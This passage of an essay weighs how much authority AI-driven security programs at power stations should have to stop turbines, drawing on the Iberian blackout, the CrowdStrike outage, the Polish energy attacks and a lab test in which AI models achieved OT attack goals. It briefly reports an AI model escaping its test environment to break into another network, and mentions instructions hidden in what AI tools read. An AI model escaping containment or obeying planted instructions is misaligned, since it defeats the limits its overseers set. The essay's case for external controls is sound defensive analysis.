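| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
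| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal lost all their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. More than 50 million people had no electricity. Portugal's grid operator restored its network by 12:22 a.m. the next day, and Spain's finished at about 4:00 a.m.

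Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that can start without it, or bring in power from a neighbouring country. In several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, local restart attempts failed and operators had to reconnect from neighbouring areas. Some local network companies and power plants also lost voice communications.

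### How local protection can bring down a grid

A generator's overvoltage protection disconnects it before high voltage can damage it. Disconnecting a little too early can raise the voltage for neighbouring generators, even though it seems cautious to the owner, because a generator that was absorbing reactive power stops doing so. The neighbours' protection may then disconnect them too, which raises the voltage further.

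The panel found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some generators were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Others tripped instantly, when a short delay might have let the voltage settle. According to Digital Substation, some also responded to voltage measured far from their connection to the grid. At least ten disconnections violated the requirements.

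Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds.

Badly set protection explains only part of the blackout. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips. Large conventional generators also controlled voltage less well than they should have. Some equipment that could have lowered the voltage was not in use because staff had to connect it by hand and did not have time.

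A simplified calculation shows why a cascade can grow so suddenly. Suppose that each megawatt lost causes the loss of another *g* megawatts, and that these losses have the same effect in turn. If the first loss is *D*, the total is

*D* + *gD* + *g*²*D* + … = *D* / (1 − *g*),

as long as *g* is less than 1. If a 400 MW power station stops and *g* is 0.5, the grid loses 800 MW in total. If *g* is 0.9, it loses 4,000 MW. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left to trip or something else stops them. The value of *g* depends on the state of the grid, so a mistaken shutdown could be harmless on one day and start a blackout on another.

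Emergency measures can fail if they were designed for a different kind of accident. Spain and Portugal automatically disconnected customers as planned, but the plans were mainly for a shortage of power, which lowers the grid's frequency. The problem this time was excessive voltage, which disconnecting customers doesn't lower and can raise. The panel's simulations suggested that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

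Some disconnections helped. T&D World reports that protective devices kept the loss of synchronism from spreading further into Europe. Banning automatic disconnection would therefore not have solved the problem.

A security program doesn't usually respond to voltage, so it wouldn't contribute to this cascade in the same way. But research designs for such programs often treat unusual physical measurements as a sign of attack, and every power station records unusual measurements during a grid disturbance. A program trained mostly on data from normal days might mistake the disturbance for an attack and shut down its plant when the grid most needed the power. A developer could test for this by running the program on recorded data from past disturbances.

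### Ten power stations with the same software

Suppose that ten power stations of 400 MW each use the same security product, and a faulty update causes it to shut them all down at once. The grid would lose 4,000 MW. EU rules require continental Europe's fastest reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, about the output of two very large reactors. Losing eight of the ten stations would be enough to exceed that limit, since seven supply 2,800 MW.

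Suppose the program mistakenly stopped each of the ten stations once in ten years, for 12 hours. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of eight stations being off together would be close to zero. But if one in ten of the mistakes had a shared cause that affected every station, all ten would stop together once a century on average. Each owner would still see only one mistaken shutdown in ten years, which is the promised rate, and might not know that the other nine used the same program.

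Losing 4,000 MW would not necessarily cause a blackout. Demand falls slightly when the grid's frequency falls, other power stations may have spare capacity, and grid operators have further emergency measures. The danger would be greater if the ten stations were close together or the grid were small. For comparison, 4,000 MW is about 16 percent of what Spain was using when its grid collapsed.

Installing updates at one station at a time would reduce the risk of many stations shutting down at once. It wouldn't help against a hidden fault that appears everywhere on the same date, or an attacker who knows how to make the security product shut stations down. The robotaxis that stalled together in Wuhan are a smaller example of many machines stopping at once.

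### Harm to patients

Blackouts kill people, though the deaths are hard to count. Press reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the Iberian blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. Such counts probably miss people who die of an existing illness that the blackout made worse.

In a 2012 paper, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout of August 2003 led to about 90 additional deaths in New York City. They compared the number of people who died with the number expected for the time of year and the weather. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the additional deaths were from disease, for which deaths rose by about 25 percent. The estimate is uncertain because it covers a single event lasting about two days.

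Hospitals usually have backup generators, so the people most at risk may be patients at home who depend on ventilators or oxygen machines. A home ventilator's battery might last a few hours, but the Iberian blackout lasted 12 to 16 hours in some places. A power station that shuts down by mistake for six hours could harm many people unless the grid makes up the lost power.

Security software can also disrupt hospitals directly, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did on 19 July 2024. TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments* reports that Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent visits because it could not open patient records or schedules. It kept emergency care open. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that 45,000 computers crashed there and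 staff switched to paper.

A 2025 study in JAMA Network Open estimated how widely the CrowdStrike outage disrupted US hospitals by checking which of their services were reachable over the internet. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that at least 759 hospitals had disruptions, affecting 1,098 services. The researchers classed 239 of these services (22 percent) as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research.

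The study did not measure whether any patient was harmed. CrowdStrike rejected the study, saying that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks ran its software and that Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage at about the same time. Some of the 759 hospitals may therefore have had problems that the update did not cause. But the experience of hospitals such as Mass General Brigham leaves little doubt that the update disrupted care.

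CrowdStrike's faulty update is probably the closest real example of a security product causing the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. The computers stopped because of an ordinary programming error, not because an AI model decided to stop them. The incident is therefore strong evidence that one supplier's mistake can reach thousands of organisations at once, but not that an AI model would misjudge an attack.

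### The outages of November 2026

A series of large computer outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI was making such failures more common. *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* (Tangermann, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which stopped air travel across the United States. Microsoft and the FAA denied that AI was responsible. The US homeland security secretary said someone in the technology industry had told him it was, but this is hearsay about an unnamed person's opinion.

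The internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) began failing on 17 November. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to patching flaws in PHP, a common programming language. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that he saw no signs of a cyberattack.

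*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a source confirmed Clayton's explanation and said that classified national security work had continued. It was not known whether AI had found the flaws. The official explanation links one outage to patching but does not establish whether AI played a part or whether haste caused the failure.

AI could become more closely linked to mistaken shutdowns. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade old computer systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. This is difficult for power stations, which often have to schedule outages weeks ahead. An attacker may use a flaw while the owner waits to patch it, but installing the patch without enough testing could cause another shutdown like the one at Hatch.

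### When a plant doesn't stop in time

Failing to shut down can be much worse than shutting down by mistake. In June 1999 a fuel pipeline ruptured near Bellingham in Washington State, killing two children and an 18-year-old and injuring eight other people. Krebs reports that a computer failure had locked out the control room just before the accident and kept technicians from relieving the pressure. There was no attacker, and a system that stopped the pumps in time might have saved three lives.

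Intruders can cause similar damage. In 2014, Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported that attackers at a steelworks had caused so many control failures that staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid, as an attacker could. A plant owner who forbids all automatic shutdowns by security software therefore also takes a risk.

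The comparison depends heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose a mistaken shutdown at the gas-fired station lasts 12 hours, while a destroyed generator takes a year to replace. With 39 mistaken shutdowns a year, the station loses 468 hours of operation. To make up for this, the program would have to prevent one attack from destroying the generator every 19 years. If it made only one mistake in ten years, preventing one such attack every 7,300 years would be enough.

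These figures count only lost electricity, not injuries. They also assume, in the program's favour, that it stops the generator in time and that the station's conventional protection would not have saved the generator. A destroyed turbine could kill someone standing beside it, while a mistaken shutdown on a cold evening could harm people many miles away, especially if nine other stations shut down at the same time.

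## Who should be able to order, block or reverse a shutdown?

A security program that must wait for permission may be too slow to stop an automated attack, but if it can act on its own, it may stop a healthy turbine. Power station owners can avoid much of this conflict by letting the program cut network connections without permission while trained staff decide whether to stop the turbine. This works only if cutting the connections doesn't harm the plant and staff have enough time and information to make a real decision.

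### The case for acting without approval

The main argument for automatic responses is speed. In a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, advanced AI models attacked an isolated network built to resemble a factory's, with real controllers and a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened.

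Let *A* be the number of minutes between an attacker's first detectable action and the damage. If detection takes *D* minutes, approval *P* and the response itself *R*, the defence works only when

*D* + *P* + *R* < *A*.

If *A* is 16 minutes, detection takes two and the response takes one, staff would have less than 13 minutes to approve the response. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* says a traditional security team takes 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the commander's approval. In the same research, an automated attacker took control of the whole network domain in six minutes. Booz Allen did this research for a product it sells, and other teams may be much quicker, but even a team three times as fast would take 15 minutes, which is still too long.

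The laboratory test also showed that some simple protections work. Firewalls and other ordinary defences slowed the models. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. The models often got around these protections, but every delay gives staff more time to decide.

Attackers are already using AI outside laboratories. On 5 December 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that since at least October they had used it to automate attacks on organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. The warning, FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review the activity afterwards. ("Super intelligence" here just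 means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order prescribes the term.)

This is strong official support for automatic responses, but the attacks the FBI describes are mostly attempts to steal data, and its advice concerns passwords and computers. Isolating an office laptop by mistake might lose someone a morning's work, which is much less serious than stopping a turbine by mistake.

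The FBI also wants organisations to require human validation before any internal AI tool that reads untrusted outside information changes system settings, because attackers can hide instructions in what the tool reads. This could well apply to a security program built on a language model, since an attacker may have written some of the messages it analyses. An owner could follow both pieces of advice by having fixed rules trigger the isolation and using the AI to advise staff on what to do next.

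### The attacks in Poland

Real attacks can be much slower than the one in Booz Allen's laboratory. On 29 December 2025, during snow and cold weather, attackers tried to sabotage Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. The farms lost contact with their grid operators but kept generating electricity.

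The attackers also tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software on the plant's computers detected and blocked the destructive program. This is good evidence for letting software respond automatically on computers, where it can block a harmful program without stopping a turbine.

According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, an intruder shut down the steam turbine and a water treatment system at a second, smaller heat and power plant. The plant's operators responded quickly, and its customers, including about 50,000 residents who depend on it for heat, lost neither heat nor electricity.

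The intruder had been active in the plant's network for 11 days before stopping the turbine. Even a security team that needed 45 minutes to approve a response would have had plenty of time if someone had recognised the intrusion. At the larger plant, signs of suspicious activity went back several months. The Polish attacks therefore support detecting intruders earlier more than they support letting software act without approval.

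### The case for approval

Human approval is valuable mainly because attacks are rare and most alarms are false. Each unnecessary stop adds wear to the machinery and exposes staff to the dangers of a restart. Staff can also find out things that the program can't, by telephoning the contractor, looking up which maintenance jobs the station has authorised, or walking over to the turbine and listening to it.

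However, knowing about maintenance can also mislead people. At the smaller Polish plant, contractors were at work when the turbine stopped, so the staff assumed one of the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. An operator who had to approve a response that morning might have refused for the same reason. A contractor's presence on site is only weak evidence that a particular login is harmless.

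The value of approval depends on how well staff distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Let *a* be the share of real attacks in which they approve a stop, and *b* the share of false alarms in which they do. Approval then multiplies the odds that the attack is real by

*a*/*b*.

The security program raises about 105 false alarms a year, and the odds that any given alarm is real are about 1 to 106. If staff approve 95 percent of justified stops and 10 percent of unjustified ones, the odds improve by a factor of 9.5, but only about 8 percent of the stops they approve would be justified, and the station would have about ten mistaken shutdowns a year. If a telephone call reduced their approval rate for unjustified stops to 1 percent, the station would have about one mistaken shutdown a year. That is still ten times the owner's limit of one in ten years, so human approval can't fully make up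 for a poor detector.

If staff approve everything, *a* and *b* are both 1, and approval adds no information. This is the main weakness of relying on a person with only seconds to decide. An operator who sees a message that an intrusion is 97 percent likely, with a button to stop the turbine, has little other information. Many people would probably press the button, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment tended to accept wrong suggestions. A better screen would show the evidence for the alarm, the maintenance booked for that night and the contractor's telephone number.

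Asking operators to approve shutdowns in a hurry can also shift blame onto them unfairly. A power station's owner could blame an operator for approving a shutdown that nobody had time to assess, much as prosecutors charged the supervisor of Uber's test car.

### One alarm, four arrangements

Suppose that at three in the morning the program at the gas-fired station detects a suspicious login on the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to reprogram the turbine's controller. The controller can normally run the turbine without the workstation. The table compares four ways to divide authority between the program and the staff, with rough times.

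| Arrangement | Time needed | Likely error | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Minutes to hours, depending on staff | The intruder acts before anyone responds | The owner, for staffing and procedures |
| Automatic action on the network, never on the process | Seconds to isolate the workstation | The program interrupts legitimate maintenance | The owner, who authorised the action |
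| Stop after a countdown that staff can cancel | The length of the countdown, perhaps five minutes | Nobody cancels a mistaken stop in time | The operator on paper, but mainly the owner, who chose the countdown |
| Full autonomy | Seconds | A false or forged alarm stops the turbine | The owner, who gave the program that power |

In each case, the program's maker may also be liable if the software was defective.

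If the security system only sends alerts, a false alarm leads to little more than a telephone call. At about two false alarms a week, staff could reasonably investigate each one. Alerts would have been fast enough for the Polish intruder but probably not for the AI model in Booz Allen's laboratory, especially if the station had no security specialist on duty at night.

Automatic action on the network is much faster. The program cuts the connection between the workstation and the controller, and the turbine keeps running. If the login belonged to a contractor, the contractor loses some time until staff restore the connection after a call.

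But network actions can cause harm. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. If the contractor were halfway through loading a new program, a sudden disconnection might leave some controllers unable to run. Before allowing the action, the owner should check for this risk and for any operator's display that runs on the workstation.

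Isolating the workstation also can't undo a change an intruder has already made, so staff should compare the controller's program with the approved copy as soon as possible. If the two differ and nobody can explain why, stopping the turbine may be the right decision, and staff will have better evidence for it than a suspicious login.

A countdown limits the delay before a shutdown and gives staff a chance to cancel it, but the turbine stops if they fail to notice. If the program began 105 unjustified countdowns a year and staff failed to cancel 1 in 20 of them, the turbine would stop by mistake about five times a year. To meet the limit of one mistaken shutdown in ten years, they could miss only 1 in 1,050. A longer countdown would help, but it would also give a real intruder more time. The cancel button should have its own wiring, or the intruder might be able to disable it.

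Full autonomy is fastest, but it turns every false alarm into a shutdown. It is hard to justify at a gas-fired station with separate conventional protection for its turbine, but it might be reasonable at a site where a shutdown does little harm. CERT Polska concluded that even losing all 30 wind and solar farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. Stopping one of them by mistake would probably cost some money but endanger nobody.

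The gas-fired station should probably let the program isolate the workstation automatically but let staff decide whether to shut down the turbine. This gives most of the benefit of a fast response, because an intruder cut off from the controller can't easily do damage during the minutes that staff spend on a telephone call.

### What the security standards require

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, protects "essential functions", which a plant needs to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep its equipment available. They include safety functions, the ordinary controls and the operators' ability to see and command the equipment.

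Under Part 3-3 of the series, published in 2013, security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. For example, a system must not lock the accounts that operators use for essential functions, even temporarily, and an identity check must not prevent a safety function from starting. Essential functions must also continue if the plant cuts its control network off from the outside.

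Isolating the engineering workstation seems compatible with these rules, as long as the controller and the operators' screens keep working. An automatic stop makes the turbine unavailable, so the owner would need a risk assessment that justifies it. The assessment should include the harm from mistaken stops as well as from intruders.

For its highest security level, Part 3-3 also calls for systems that support dual approval, in which two people must agree to an action that could seriously affect the process. It advises against dual approval when people's safety depends on an immediate response, as in an emergency shutdown. A suspicious login doesn't seem to be that kind of emergency unless there is also a sign of physical danger.

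The NIST guide to OT security, SP 800-82, takes the same approach. Its rule that no security measure may impair safety applies even to ordinary office precautions. For example, NIST advises against screens that lock after a few idle minutes where an operator may need to respond to an emergency at once. The plant could instead keep the screen in a room with controlled access. The guide is voluntary for private companies, and IEC 62443 is generally binding only where a law or contract requires it. Neither sets a maximum rate of mistaken shutdowns, so the owner has to choose one.

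### Separate authority to stop, block and restart

Ordering, blocking and reversing a shutdown carry different risks, so the same person or program shouldn't necessarily be able to do all three.

Anyone who sees physical danger should be able to press an emergency stop button without approval. The turbine's own protection system should also act without approval, and neither the security program nor an operator at a computer should be able to block it. But if the security program can request a stop, the control-room operator should be able to refuse, because the request is based only on an inference.

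Restarting should be harder than stopping, with one person confirming that the machine is fit to run and another confirming that the intruder no longer has access. At the smaller Polish plant, staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruder remained active in the network until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. According to CERT Polska, this shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs.

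With residents depending on the plant for heat in winter, it was reasonable to hurry. But a restart plan, written and tested in advance, might have let staff work quickly without destroying evidence or leaving the intruder connected. For example, it could tell them to:

1. disconnect the control network from outside links;
2. save the logs and a copy of each controller's program;
3. check that the backups match the last approved version;
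4. reload the controllers and test their protection before restarting the turbine.

A controller can also send its logs continuously to a separate computer, so staff can reset it immediately without losing those records. The owner should rehearse the whole plan, including on a night shift, because a backup that nobody has reloaded may not work.

### Limits that the program cannot change

The owner should list which actions the program may take, on which equipment and for how long, much as Ghanem's catalogue does. The owner should also enforce these limits outside the program, because the list has little value if the program can ignore it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model left its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. This was one of several reports that year of AI agents exceeding their instructions.

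At the gas-fired station, a firewall could reject every command except the one that isolates the workstation, and the program would have no password for the firewall. Many controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their programs. Engineers would have the inconvenience of turning the key before starting work, but an intruder or a faulty program would find the switch very hard to get around remotely.

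Owners and grid operators also need to limit how many sites one product can stop. If the grid operator wanted to keep half of the 3,000 MW emergency reserve for ordinary failures, the product should be able to stop at most three of the ten 400 MW stations that use it, or 1,200 MW in total, without a person's approval.

A central computer could count the stops and block the fourth, but it would connect ten otherwise separate stations, and an attacker could target it. It would be simpler to decide in advance which three stations may have automatic stops and leave the command out of the software at the other seven. Someone would need to know which stations use the product, and the grid operator is probably best placed to find out, since owners can't see what their competitors have installed.

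### Running without the network

Staff will be less tempted to stop a turbine if they can disconnect the control network from everything outside the station and still run the turbine safely from the control room. The owner should test this for at least a day, because the control system may unexpectedly depend on something outside the station, such as a time signal or a supplier's licence server. Staff should also practise running the essential equipment by hand, and each shift needs enough of them to do so.

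Electrical islanding, by contrast, means running part of a power system separately from the main grid. Some power stations can disconnect from the grid and keep running at low output, supplying only their own pumps and controls. They can then reconnect much sooner than if they had stopped completely. But the drop from full load is abrupt, and the station doesn't always keep running, so this needs testing too.

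If staff decide to stop the generator, they should warn the grid operator first if they safely can. A 400 MW station that reduces its output by 20 MW a minute takes 20 minutes to stop, which gives other power stations time to make up the loss and causes less wear than a trip. However, a gradual stop relies on a controller that the intruder may have altered. If the turbine is already behaving dangerously, staff should stop it at once and call the grid operator afterwards.

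The warning shouldn't depend on the station's ordinary data link. The Polish wind and solar farms lost their links to the grid operators during the attack, and an intruder at the gas-fired station might be able to cut its link too. A separate telephone line and an agreed list of contacts would be enough.

### Recording and reporting each stop

The logs should show who or what ordered each stop, what evidence was available at the time, and who approved, cancelled or reversed it. In 2026, a British power plant shut down for four days, reportedly after Iranian-backed hackers broke in. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that key details, including the type of plant, were still unknown in late August. Public reports also don't make clear whether the hackers stopped the plant or staff did so as a precaution, which such logs would help to establish.

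Owners should report unexplained stops even when they don't suspect an attack. The smaller Polish plant notified CERT Polska of its outage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that had taken place the same day, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* contrasts CERT Polska's call for such reports with the narrower reporting duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

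Reporting every brief fault would create a lot of work, and the authorities might miss the important reports among the trivial ones. A reasonable minimum would be to report every stop that a security program ordered and every stop that staff could not explain within a few days. The owner should also count the stops that the program requested and staff refused. After a year, the owner would have a much better estimate of the program's false-alarm rate than after a four-week trial.
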